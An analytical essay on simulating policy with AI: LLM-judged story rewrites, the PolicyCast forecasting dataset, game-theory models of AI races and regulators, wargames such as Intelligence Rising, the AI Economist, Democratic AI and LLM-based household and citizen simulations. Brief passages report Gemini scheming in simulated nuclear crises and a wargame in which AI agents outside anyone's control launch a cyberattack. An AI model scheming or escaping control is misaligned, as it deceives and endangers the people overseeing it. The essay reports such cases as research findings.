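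Severity ratings from human raters fell less in 2024. With Article 50 in force, they dropped by 0.67 for stories about manipulation and 0.56 for stories about unemployment. Every average in the table is well above both figures. The comparison is rough because the studies used different rules and different LLMs, but the search also favours policies that happened to get a good rewrite or a generous rating.

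### How well the simulated judges match people

The human ratings from 2024 were a poor standard to copy because the raters hardly agreed with each other. Average agreement was 0.07, where 1 means full agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. The researchers therefore recruited 109 new raters for 18 of the stories, with six stories for each of the three harms. Each person rated six stories, so each story received about 36 ratings.

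Averaging over more people makes the ratings much more reliable. By a standard formula, if a single person's rating has a reliability of 0.07, the average of six people has a reliability of about 0.31 and the average of 36 people about 0.73. The simulated judges' ratings correlated with the new averages at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. The researchers found no sign that the simulated judges' ratings matched one demographic group better than another.

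These correlations are fairly high, but they come from only 18 stories. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.51 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.79, and about 0.2 to 0.84 for the correlation of 0.62.

The correlations also measure something slightly different from what the search needs, because its formula uses the change in ratings between the original story and its rewritten version. A judge could achieve a high correlation by correctly rating stories about manipulation as more severe than stories about unemployment, yet be unable to tell which of two laws improves the same story more. The researchers report no comparison between the simulated judges and people on that change. They did compare o3-mini with two of Anthropic's Claude models, which gave lower ratings, but the changes between versions did not differ significantly. This is some evidence that the result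 isn't peculiar to one LLM, but it doesn't show that people would see the same changes.

A better test, and an easy one, would be to have people rate the rewritten stories for the top policies and for some from the middle of the ranking, without knowing which were which. If they rated the top policies' stories no higher, the search would have been optimising for the judges' quirks. With equal weights, the search may not be necessary, because there are only 253 ways to choose one or two of the 22 workable actions against political manipulation, and the program could score them all.

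The simulated judges were less accurate on stories that people disagreed about more. The researchers take this as a sign that their model represents the average person, as they intended, rather than any small group. But a law on AI in the news could matter most to a small group, such as the people targeted by false stories.

### Who set the costs

The experts who set the costs were the study's four authors, whose combined knowledge covers policy, law, journalism and AI. They rated each action independently, and their agreement was moderate (0.48). If any of them judged an action legally or technically unworkable, that judgment overrode the other ratings.

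Some of the simulated judges' verdicts are hard to reconcile. They gave the lowest possible cost to the government raising awareness of the harms of AI. But at least one of them judged a proposal on the list for sensationalism, that the government raise national awareness of the harms of AI-generated news, to be unworkable.

A more serious problem concerns labels on AI-assisted content. The proposal that news publishers add them has the lowest cost, while the proposal that the government require them in journalism is classed as unworkable. Yet the program tells the LLM that every selected action was "enacted via legislation", so the voluntary proposal gets the benefits of a legal duty at the cost of a voluntary step. The EU has already legislated a limited form of this duty in Article 50, the provision that Barnett and her colleagues had tested two years earlier.

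Outsiders can find such problems because the study publishes its code, its prompts, and the cost and popularity of every action. Anyone who disagrees with a cost can change it and rerun the search, which costs about $60 to $180 and takes a couple of days of computing. The people who would live under the rules had less influence. Members of the public proposed and rated the actions, but they were paid online participants rather than a representative sample. News publishers, who would have to carry out many of the actions, were not on the cost panel.

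### Perceived harm and actual harm

Even perfect agreement with human raters would not show that a policy works. The raters judge how bad a story seems, and an LLM has already decided what the policy does in that story. The study never compares the results with what happened under a real law. The paper states that its data reflect perceived rather than actual harm reduction.

One of their examples shows how much these can differ. In the original story, Jenna is a journalist who has lost her job to an AI system. The recommended policy is that publishers strengthen the human element in journalism and limit the use of AI in news stories. In the rewritten version, Jenna reads a newspaper full of warm, personal reporting, with a headline handwritten in ink, but her old newsroom is "a quiet relic on a foggy street". A reader may well find this version less distressing, although Jenna has not got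 her job back.

The instructions to the LLM also affect how much harm remains, because it must not introduce any resolution to the harm or comment on whether the legislation works. This may stop it from writing a happy ending for every law, but it could also hide the benefits of a law that would solve the problem. The judges are instructed to treat labels that people ignore as weak protection, so the score for a labelling rule depends heavily on whether readers in the rewritten story notice the label.

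No policymaker has yet tried the method. The authors want policymakers to use it early on to find options that deserve closer study, then evaluate those options by established methods such as controlled trials. They call the recommended policies a starting point for deliberation and say they use "optimal" only in its mathematical sense. They also reject using LLMs to propose the actions or rate the stories without human data, which would leave the public out altogether.

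For that limited purpose, the method is useful because it brings in proposals that experts might not have considered and requires policymakers to state how much they care about cost and popularity before they see the result. An action that keeps appearing under different weights may be worth a closer look. But the data-transparency rule, which appeared in 69% of the final policies against political manipulation, is also the most popular action on the list, so a ministry could have found it by reading the survey results, without a simulation.

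### Checking predictions against the record

Testing simulations of AI policy against real policies requires a record of what those policies did. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for this, PolicyCast (earlier called GPS-Bench), which contains 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses from sources such as law firms, think tanks and news organisations. For each policy, an LLM receives only evidence dated before the decision and predicts whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether each group will gain or lose. The training set contains policies from before 2024, and the test set contains later ones.

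Whether a bill passes is the easiest of these to check, but plain accuracy is misleading, as it was for the foot-and-mouth model. Only 14 of 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015 became law, so always answering "no" would be right 97% of the time. Le and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of a forecaster's accuracy on passed bills and its accuracy on failed bills, under which always answering "no" scores 0.50.

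In GPS-Bench, an LLM scored 0.80 when it read a description of the bill and 0.89 when it also received a list of the events leading up to it. But a rule based only on the policy's jurisdiction scored 0.86, so most of the LLM's apparent political insight could be knowledge that Congress passes few bills. On 329 US bills, where that shortcut was not available, LLMs that saw only the titles scored 0.51 and 0.55, hardly better than chance.

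An LLM may also have memorized the outcome from its training data. Le and colleagues relied mainly on an old version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021, but it still correctly answered four out of six questions about outcomes from 2023 or later. A clean test needs bills that were decided after the model's training. Failed bills are especially scarce because a bill does not officially fail until the legislature adjourns, and Le and colleagues found only three. The current version of the dataset scores predictions of passage on just 99 bills with known outcomes.

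They have a good solution to this, which is to forecast results that no LLM can have memorised. They have stored 68 dated predictions about pending bills and will score them after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Who gains and who loses

The best results in PolicyCast are for predicting whether policies would benefit or harm 12 broad groups. Le and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the earlier policies and tested it on later ones. It scored 0.85 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives benefits and harms equal weight. Much larger models without this training scored at least 0.17 lower.

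The 0.85 partly measures agreement with another LLM. According to GPS-Bench, the labels for this test combine human judgements with that LLM's, and the training data include both kinds, so the small model may have learned partly to agree with the LLM. On a separate set of cases that humans had curated, training raised its score from 0.60 to 0.72. This is still a worthwhile improvement, but the cases differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.85.

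Giving each group its own LLM agent made the predictions worse. A single LLM that considered all the affected groups together scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher on a more detailed test. It can identify that a rule restricting online platforms may help consumers, while an agent assigned only one group's interests tends to predict that every bill affects that group. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02, and several rounds of discussion brought no consistent gain.

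The agents in these negotiations often seem to have accepted a proposal because it reminded them that an option existed, rather than because the argument persuaded them. Le and colleagues replayed 121 proposals that agents had accepted from a partner. Agents chose the proposed action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% of the time after the partner's full argument, and 40.5% of the time when the action was merely listed as an available option, with no argument.

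The instructions had a similar effect in a simulation of the 2022 US controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Thirteen agents representing governments, companies and others formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both a US and a Chinese actor. When the researchers told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did. An official who saw only one of these results might conclude that a deal was impossible or that it was likely, depending on which one they saw.

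PolicyCast is a much harder test than asking whether a story sounds less severe, because plausible prose is not enough to pass it. But it tests predictions about a policy's fate and about who experts thought would gain or lose. Its labels show only the direction of an effect, and they don't measure its size, anyone's welfare, or whether the policy achieved its purpose. In the simulated chip dispute, the agent for US chipmakers predicted that the export controls would harm them, which fits the $5.5 billion that the chipmaker Nvidia later wrote off. The agents for the US government predicted that the controls would benefit it, while China's agents predicted that China would benefit from a push for self-reliance. Even if all these predictions were correct, Congress would still not know whether the controls had slowed China's progress in AI.

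## Games of AI developers, regulators and users

Some researchers base advice about AI regulation on models that use almost no data. Each model is a game with a few players, their possible strategies, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. The modeller chooses the payoffs, so it matters whether the advice still holds under different ones.

### How cutting corners spreads

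Suppose two developers share a market worth €100 million. Safety testing costs each of them €10 million. A developer that skips it while its rival tests launches first and takes €70 million of the market. Skipping also leads to accidents, which cost the developer €15 million on average. One developer's payoffs, in millions of euros, are then:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
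| Test | 40 | 20 |
| Skip testing | 55 | 35 |

Skipping pays €15 million more whatever the rival does, but if both skip, each earns €35 million instead of €40 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. If a regulator catches half of those who skip, a fine of €20 million costs them €10 million on average, which is less than the €15 million they gain. Skipping stops being the better choice once the fine exceeds €30 million.

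Evolutionary game theory doesn't require developers to work this out. They copy whoever is doing well. In the usual version, developer A compares its payoff with that of developer B and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (B's payoff − A's payoff)))

where β sets how strongly success attracts imitators. If β is 0.1 and B earns 15 more by skipping tests, A copies B with a probability of 82%, while B would copy A with a probability of only 18%. Skipping therefore spreads through a population of developers. Now and then a developer also tries a strategy at random, and the modeller calculates how much of the time each strategy prevails in the long run.

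### When regulating a race helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a race for supremacy in a field of AI. Developers earn a little at each step, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Developers who neglect safety avoid its cost and move faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. The model averages winnings over the length of the race, so if careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, a prize worth 100 to a careful winner is worth 150 to a careless one. Two careful developers get 50 each on average. If carelessness carries a 60% risk of disaster, a careless developer racing a careful one gets 40% of 150, or 60, and the careful one gets nothing. Two careless developers get 30 each. A developer gets more by being careless whatever the other does,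 so carelessness spreads and everyone ends up with 30 instead of 50.

In general, if careless developers are s times as fast as careful ones, developers are stuck in this way when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or between 33% and 78% in this example. Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. Above 78%, imitation favours safety anyway. Below 33%, developers earn more if they are all careless, and Han and colleagues warn that enforcing safety could reduce social welfare.

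But "social welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. With a 20% risk of disaster, careless developers earn 60 each instead of 50. People a disaster might hurt could reasonably object to that trade-off, but the model leaves them out. An extension of the model divides the damage among the developers but still excludes the public.

The advice also depends on what happens to the prize after a disaster. In the payoff table, a careful developer gets none of it even if its careless rival fails. Suppose instead that the survivor wins. With a 60% risk, a careful developer facing a careless one gets 60, and two careless developers get 48 each. Imitation then leads to a mixture in which about 45% of developers are careless and the average payoff is about 54.5. Forcing everyone to be careful would lower that average to 50, so changing this one assumption reverses the advice.

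In a very long race, steady income matters more than the prize. Han and colleagues find that developers may then be too cautious, and that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking. For example, their formulas show that with a 40% risk of disaster and a 30% chance of being caught at each step, careless developers earn about 1.1 per step and careful ones 1.0, yet imitation among developers favours caution. This assumes that safety costs 1, half of each developer's share of the income. If it costs 0.8, careful developers earn 1.2, more than careless ones, and there is no longer a case for encouraging risk.

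The study describes its model as "directly useful for policy makers and researchers". It shows that competition can trap developers in an outcome they would all like to escape, and that adding more competitors makes this more likely. But a government would need to know the risk of disaster, the cost of safety and the length of the race to tell which advice applied, and the study says that such data are not yet available.

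### Regulators with no reason to regulate

In that model, careless developers get caught with a fixed probability. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, make enforcement a choice. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Developers find safety worthwhile if

penalty × share of users who trust × share of regulators who enforce > cost of safety

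Trust matters because a developer that sells nothing incurs no penalty. The study sets the penalty at 1.5 and the cost of safety at 0.5. If 80% of users trust the system and half of regulators enforce, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.6, so developers do better by building safely. If trust falls to 60%, the expected penalty drops to 0.45, which is less than the cost of safety, and they no longer do.

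Regulators, however, receive a payoff of 4 whenever a user adopts the system, whether or not they enforce the rules. Enforcement only lowers their payoff, so they stop enforcing, and then even an enormous penalty deters nobody. Alalawi and colleagues try adding a reward for regulators who catch unsafe developers. This can produce a cycle in which developers become safe, regulators find nobody to catch and stop looking, and unsafe development returns.

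The study's other remedy is to let users see each regulator's record and adopt AI only if that record is good. A lax regulator then loses its income of 4. If enforcement costs 0.5, it pays for itself once more than an eighth of users behave this way. If it costs 5, which is more than the income a lax regulator would lose, it can't pay for itself without a reward. The study's conclusion that this remedy works only when regulation is cheap enough follows directly from these numbers.

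Its conclusion about penalties is more robust, because it holds for a penalty of any size and any positive cost of enforcement, as long as regulators' income doesn't depend on doing their job. The conclusion might fail if officials feared a scandal or cared about public safety. The model therefore gives good reason to ask what a regulator gains by enforcing a rule, but it doesn't show how large a fine or budget should be.

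Users in this model learn a regulator's record for free. A newer model, *Trust or Check?* (2026), treats trust as checking on developers less often, and makes checking costly. It finds that cheaper checking is important for getting developers to behave well, because otherwise they can shift more and more risk onto their users.

### Replacing the equations with LLMs

Several of the same researchers then had LLMs play this game. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) prompted one LLM agent to act as the user, another as the developer and a third as the regulator. Each agent received a description of the game and its payoffs and chose between its two options without communicating with the others. All three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and on Mistral Large in others. They played either once or for ten rounds.

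The study's main finding is that LLM agents are more "pessimistic" than the equations predict, meaning that they trust less and break the rules more. For example, in single games where users couldn't see the regulator's record, GPT-4o's users mostly refused to trust the AI, while the equations usually predicted that users would adopt it even though developers and regulators were both cutting corners. But "pessimistic" doesn't fit GPT-4o's regulators, because they enforced the rules more often than the equations predicted.

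The results for single games in which users could see the regulator's record are even harder to fit under that headline:

| | Enforcement is cheap | Enforcement is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Trust, enforcement and safe AI | Little or no lasting trust |
| GPT-4o | Trust, enforcement and safe AI | Still mostly trust and compliance |
| Mistral Large | No trust, no enforcement, unsafe AI | No trust, no enforcement, unsafe AI |

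Publishing regulators' records seems to build trust when GPT-4o plays the agents and destroy it when Mistral Large does. Over ten rounds the two models nearly swapped places, as GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's agents became less cooperative at first and then recovered. When the agents had personalities, such as a strict regulator or a cautious user, both LLMs mostly produced distrust and rule-breaking.

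Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the LLMs may have absorbed real-world distrust of regulators from their training data. The study compares LLMs with equations and has no human players, so it can't show whether the LLMs or the equations are closer to how people behave when the two disagree. Buscemi and colleagues warn against automating governance and compare choosing an LLM to choosing a different sample of people for an experiment.

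Newer LLMs also differ from one another. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude managed escalation much as experienced human leaders do, GPT was prone to wishful thinking, and Gemini schemed.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, which implies that either side would break a treaty to slow down. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, show when that description is right. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most tasks that now require human thinking. In their model, each country develops it at a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer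 a cost c from the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 16. If c is 10, a country gains by accelerating no matter what its rival does, so a treaty would need penalties. If c is 20, neither country wants to accelerate as long as it believes the other won't, so a treaty would mainly need to give each side a way to check on the other.

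*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion by varying the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a stable agreement becomes possible once that chance exceeds 10%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding risks that accumulate and threaten everyone can make cooperation possible.

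Abraham and colleagues find that in all their games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. This makes verification valuable on either side of the threshold. But the result depends on the assumption that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If two accelerating countries cause twice the danger and c is 20, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 20 by accelerating and 24 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game.

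### People around a table

Human players can try options that no modeller has listed. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise about a race to transformative AI, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team picks up to two actions of any kind, such as a new law or a cyberattack, and decides which AI research to fund. The teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power, sometimes rolling dice.

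*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Companies tended to stress safety to governments while neglecting it themselves, and countries that were falling behind often attacked to stop the leader. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

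That last result is striking because many of the players knew about AI risk and some worked on it. But the game is set up as a race, and players face no real consequences for risking a catastrophe. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Almost half of the games took place in Britain, and players came mostly through word of mouth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits and describe the game as mainly educational.

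Over the years, the games also made the facilitators more accepting of China winning the race, especially under an agreement protecting Western countries' autonomy. Players usually portrayed China's government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. But the players were mostly American and European, so their portrayal is evidence of how they imagine the Chinese government rather than of how it would act.

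RAND has since run shorter exercises for policymakers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format in which 10 to 16 people advise the US president on an AI crisis, usually playing senior national security officials. In four runs of one scenario, participants faced a huge cyberattack that turned out to come from AI agents outside anyone's control. Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed, and they wanted better ways to identify an attacker quickly. Smith and colleagues will not judge which policies are best until they have analysed many more runs. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts taking part.

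In another scenario, China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found across six runs that participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. In terms of Abraham and colleagues' model, participants brought their own values of A − B and c. Discussion may have made those values explicit, but agreement would not have shown that they were correct.

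In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the think tank CIGI co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI scenarios. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately, but calls its findings preliminary and asks for more detailed work. A later Canadian policy brief, RAS-NSA's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, says the exercise "concluded governments must prepare now" for AI that could match or surpass humans within five years. A day of discussing scenarios can't establish how soon such AI will arrive, though preparing for it may well be wise.

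## Letting a simulated economy choose the tax rule

The models of AI regulation compare a few rules that the modeller wrote beforehand. Researchers have also built simulations that generate the rule. The two best-known examples were published in 2022. One designed taxes for a toy economy, based on the researchers' definition of a good result. The other designed a way of sharing money in an investment game, using a system trained to win votes.

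### How the AI Economist sets taxes

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid on which four or ten simulated workers collect wood and stone. They can trade these materials or use one unit of each to build a house, which earns 10 to 30 coins depending on the builder's skill. A worker's utility falls with effort and rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less than the last. At the start of every year, a simulated planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Rates can range from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, which allows about 1.8 billion tax schedules. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers.

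The workers and the planner all use reinforcement learning: they try different actions and come to favour those that earn the most reward. A worker's reward is its own utility, and the planner's is a score for the whole economy. These two levels of learning can easily disrupt each other. If the planner starts with high random taxes, the workers may learn that work is never worth the effort, and the planner then learns from an economy in which nobody works. The researchers therefore gradually introduced the penalty for effort and then taxes, and trained the workers on many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise.

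Some realistic behaviour emerged that nobody had programmed. Unskilled workers gathered materials and sold them to skilled builders. High earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates.

In the best-known experiments, the planner's objective function was

score = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all own the same amount. The objective multiplies the two, so raising equality from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth losing up to a sixth of all income. Someone might reasonably think a sixth is too much or too little.

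### Two scores for three households

In an invented economy, three households earn €10,000, €50,000 and €90,000 when there is no tax. The government taxes all income at one rate and shares the revenue equally. For every ten points of tax, each household's earnings fall by 8% of what it would earn untaxed. After tax and the shared payment, they have (in thousands of euros):

| Tax rate | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Total | Equality | Equality × total |
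|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 50.0 | 90.0 | 150 | 0.47 | 70.0 |
| 20% | 15.1 | 42.0 | 68.9 | 126 | 0.57 | 72.2 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 | 90 | 0.73 | 66.0 |

Among tax rates in steps of ten points, the AI Economist's score is highest at 20%. A government that wanted the poorest household to have as much as possible, an aim associated with the philosopher John Rawls, would choose 50%. Above that rate, earnings fall so much that even the poorest household loses. Both aims are defensible, and both choices rest on the same forecast. Neither score counts the free time people gain by working less.

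The choice of score also affected which existing tax system looked better in the real experiments. Zheng and colleagues tried a second objective, a sum of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with less money. A standard formula from economics always beat a simplified version of the US income tax on that measure, but the US tax often won when the score was equality times productivity.

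### The gain over a standard formula

That formula, from the economist Emmanuel Saez, calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. Zheng and colleagues report that their planner beat it on equality times productivity by more than 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. On the weighted sum of utilities, the gains were 8% and 2%.

In a simpler economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as the formula, which is good evidence that the learning method works. On the grid, the formula does worse because it assumes that workers don't affect one another. When the planner raises the tax on the top builder's income, that builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the gatherers earn less even though their tax rates haven't changed.

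The comparison was fair to Saez in one respect, since the researchers tried many values for how strongly incomes respond to tax and kept the one that gave his formula its best score. But they tested the planner in the same simulated world where they had trained it, with workers who only maximise a known utility. The paper claims that the method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the workers adapt to each new tax. These workers can adapt only by gathering, trading, building or resting, whereas real taxpayers can also hire an accountant or move abroad.

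Zheng and colleagues state that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". Salesforce, the software company whose research arm built the system, was less careful in its announcement, calling the results a solid indication that AI-designed policies are "more effective than traditional economic methods".

### What happened with human players

An earlier version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), also tested a tax schedule on people. American online workers played the game in groups of four for real money. The researchers removed trading because they could not design a usable interface for it. This also removed the interaction that had made the Saez formula do badly. They divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because the human players earned less than the simulated workers.

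Over 51 games with human players, the AI's schedule did about as well as the Saez and US taxes, and better than no tax, on equality multiplied by productivity. In 60 further games, it beat all three on a score that gives more weight to poorer players. It is encouraging that a schedule learned from simulated workers did not fail with people. But they played under one fixed schedule. The planner that beat the Saez formula by 16% among simulated workers adjusts its rates every year, and nobody tested it with people.

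The researchers also dropped 14 games in which total output was under 1,000 coins, mainly to exclude players who had lost their connection or stood still. But output is half of the main score, and taxes can affect it, so this filter could have changed the comparison. People also blocked one another's way to the wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

### Training a rule to win votes

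In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid choosing the objective themselves. The team, mostly at DeepMind, used a four-player game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three all receive the same amount, which is 10 or fewer. Everyone decides how much to pay into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

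Suppose the rich player pays in 5 of 10 coins and the others pay in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Three standard rules would divide it as follows, and the last column gives the share of votes that the AI's rule won against each:

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
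| In proportion to coins paid in ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins paid in ("liberal egalitarian") | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares reward people who pay in nothing, the second rule preserves the initial inequality, and under the third, the rich player in this example gets back less than it paid in.

To find a better rule, the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in about 4,000 earlier sessions. People had mostly voted for whichever rule paid them more relative to the coins they received, so the researchers had the simulated players vote the same way. A reinforcement-learning system then looked for the rule that would win the most simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the standard ones. Finally, 2,508 new people played ten rounds under the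 AI's rule and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

The winning rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. When players' starting coins were most unequal, however, it got only 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

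Two further experiments tested whether the AI and the human data were needed. In one, 61 experienced players trained for about an hour as referees and earned £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule to the referees' decisions by 63.3% to 36.7%. In the other, the researchers trained a rival system on perfectly selfish, calculating players instead of imitations of people. Its rule paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one. When real people played under it, the rich players soon stopped paying in, everyone ended up with less, and 57.2% of players preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. This result is also a reason for caution about the AI Economist, whose simulated workers are calculating players of much the same kind.

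### When the majority is wrong

Koster and colleagues argue that their approach relieves researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, of having to choose the objective, but it relieves them of only part of that choice. Voters decided which rule won after the researchers had decided that a majority should settle it, that votes should count equally, and that there would be three poorer players for every rich one.

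In the three-household economy above, the middle and richest households are both better off with no tax than with any other rate. If each household votes for the rate that gives it the most income, no tax wins by two votes to one, and the poorest household is left with €10,000 instead of €15,100 or €18,000. Each vote counts the same regardless of how badly the household needs the money, so a system trained to win votes would learn to recommend no tax.

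Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, the "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less acute in their game because the poorer players outnumber the rich. One remedy they suggest is to add protections for minorities to the objective, much as constitutions do. That would help, but researchers or officials would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, so they would again be setting part of the objective.

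The winning rule could treat a minority badly outside the game. Any player can contribute half of their coins, so it seems fair to give little to those who don't. But a sick person may be unable to contribute that share. No player was in that position, so we can't tell from the votes what people would think of the rule if some were.

The vote-winning rule is at least easy to dispute. It has no memory of earlier rounds, so Koster and colleagues could chart what each player gets for any set of contributions. A critic can look at the chart and object to the cut-off at one half. Zheng and colleagues published their code, but they concede that they cannot give an intuitive explanation of the taxes it produces, which are high for middle incomes and lower on either side. Koster and colleagues also reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to decide which policies to adopt. It is still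 an open question whether winning votes in a game gives a rule any authority over people who never played.

### Households made of language models

Since 2025, researchers have replaced the reinforcement-learning workers with LLM agents. *TaxAgent* (2025) simulates 50 LLM households over ten years and compares taxes designed by an LLM with the same three alternatives used in the AI Economist. In *LLM Economist*, an LLM planner adjusts the tax brackets using only what it reads in its prompt. In one test, the planner improved on the baseline by 93%, while a tuned Saez schedule improved on the baseline by 114%. Where the Saez schedule did better, the LLM had set lower rates, which kept people working but redistributed less.

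The largest of these projects, *S²-MAS* from the University of Hong Kong (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on the households and leaves the choice of policy to its users. It builds 500 million synthetic household profiles from survey data and trains a small language model on 2.9 million examples to choose as such households would. For people outside its training data, the model correctly predicted 74.6% of their recorded answers to questions about their finances, compared with 71.8% for always guessing the most common answer to each question. Its accuracy drops by about five points when it is given someone else's profile, which shows that it does use the profiles. None of the 13 outside models in the full test, some of them far larger, was as accurate as always guessing the most common answer, though many were better at predicting less common answers.

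This test covers only what people said in a survey, under the conditions in which they answered it. It doesn't show whether they would do what they said or how their choices would change under a new policy. In one simulation of 12 million households, the researchers raised both the price of a planned purchase and the household's credit limit from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan. All 2.4 million households whose decision-maker was 65 or over put off the purchase in both cases, a result that Li and colleagues say needs checking against real demand. In a smaller experiment, a similar change raised average spending by 17,148 yuan when the model's instructions were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese.

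Li and colleagues also studied a real reform, China's income-tax cut of October 2018, and compared forecasts with what 1,060 urban households spent that year. The best model's average error was 3.4% smaller than that of a model of perfectly rational households, but only 2.1% smaller than that of a forecast that nobody's spending would change. Two-thirds of each forecast was the household's earlier spending carried forward, and the average forecast was still almost 20% too low.

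A finance ministry would want to know how much of the tax cut people would spend. On average, the households gained about 221 yuan from it by December. The model with the most accurate annual forecasts estimated that the cut reduced their spending by 904 yuan, while a smaller model from the same project estimated that it increased their spending by 503 yuan. The spending records can't show which estimate is closer, because nobody observed these households without the tax cut.

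## Simulated citizens in place of the public

A government could survey LLM households about a proposed AI rule instead of what they would buy, and see which groups object before paying for any interviews. This helps only if the LLM's answers are similar to those the affected people would give.

The idea of simulating citizens is more than 60 years old. In 1960, a company called Simulmatics sorted over 100,000 people from old opinion polls into 480 types of voter for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. It estimated how each type would vote if Kennedy's Catholicism became a bigger issue, using rules that its researchers had to write. An LLM can answer almost any question without such rules, including questions no pollster has asked.

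### From a few traits to a two-hour interview

The simplest simulated citizens have only a few demographic traits each, such as age, state, party and education, and the mix of traits across the group matches the population's.

Digital twins get much more information. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most detailed versions. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, asking for their life story and improvising follow-up questions. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. To predict one of a person's survey answers, the researchers gave an LLM the interview transcript and that person's other answers, and told it to imitate the person. They left out questions that overlapped closely with anything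 the person had already been asked. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Companies already sell this kind of simulation. Stanford researchers who pioneered the interview method founded Simile, which has raised $100 million. A competitor, Aaru, reached a headline valuation of $1 billion in 2025. The polling company Gallup is working with Simile and has interviewed about 1,000 members of its panel since autumn 2025 to build and test simulated respondents. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, report that the simulated answers to some questions came close enough to the panel's to justify further work, particularly on topics the interviews had covered. The announcement gives no error figures, so readers cannot tell from it how accurate the method is.

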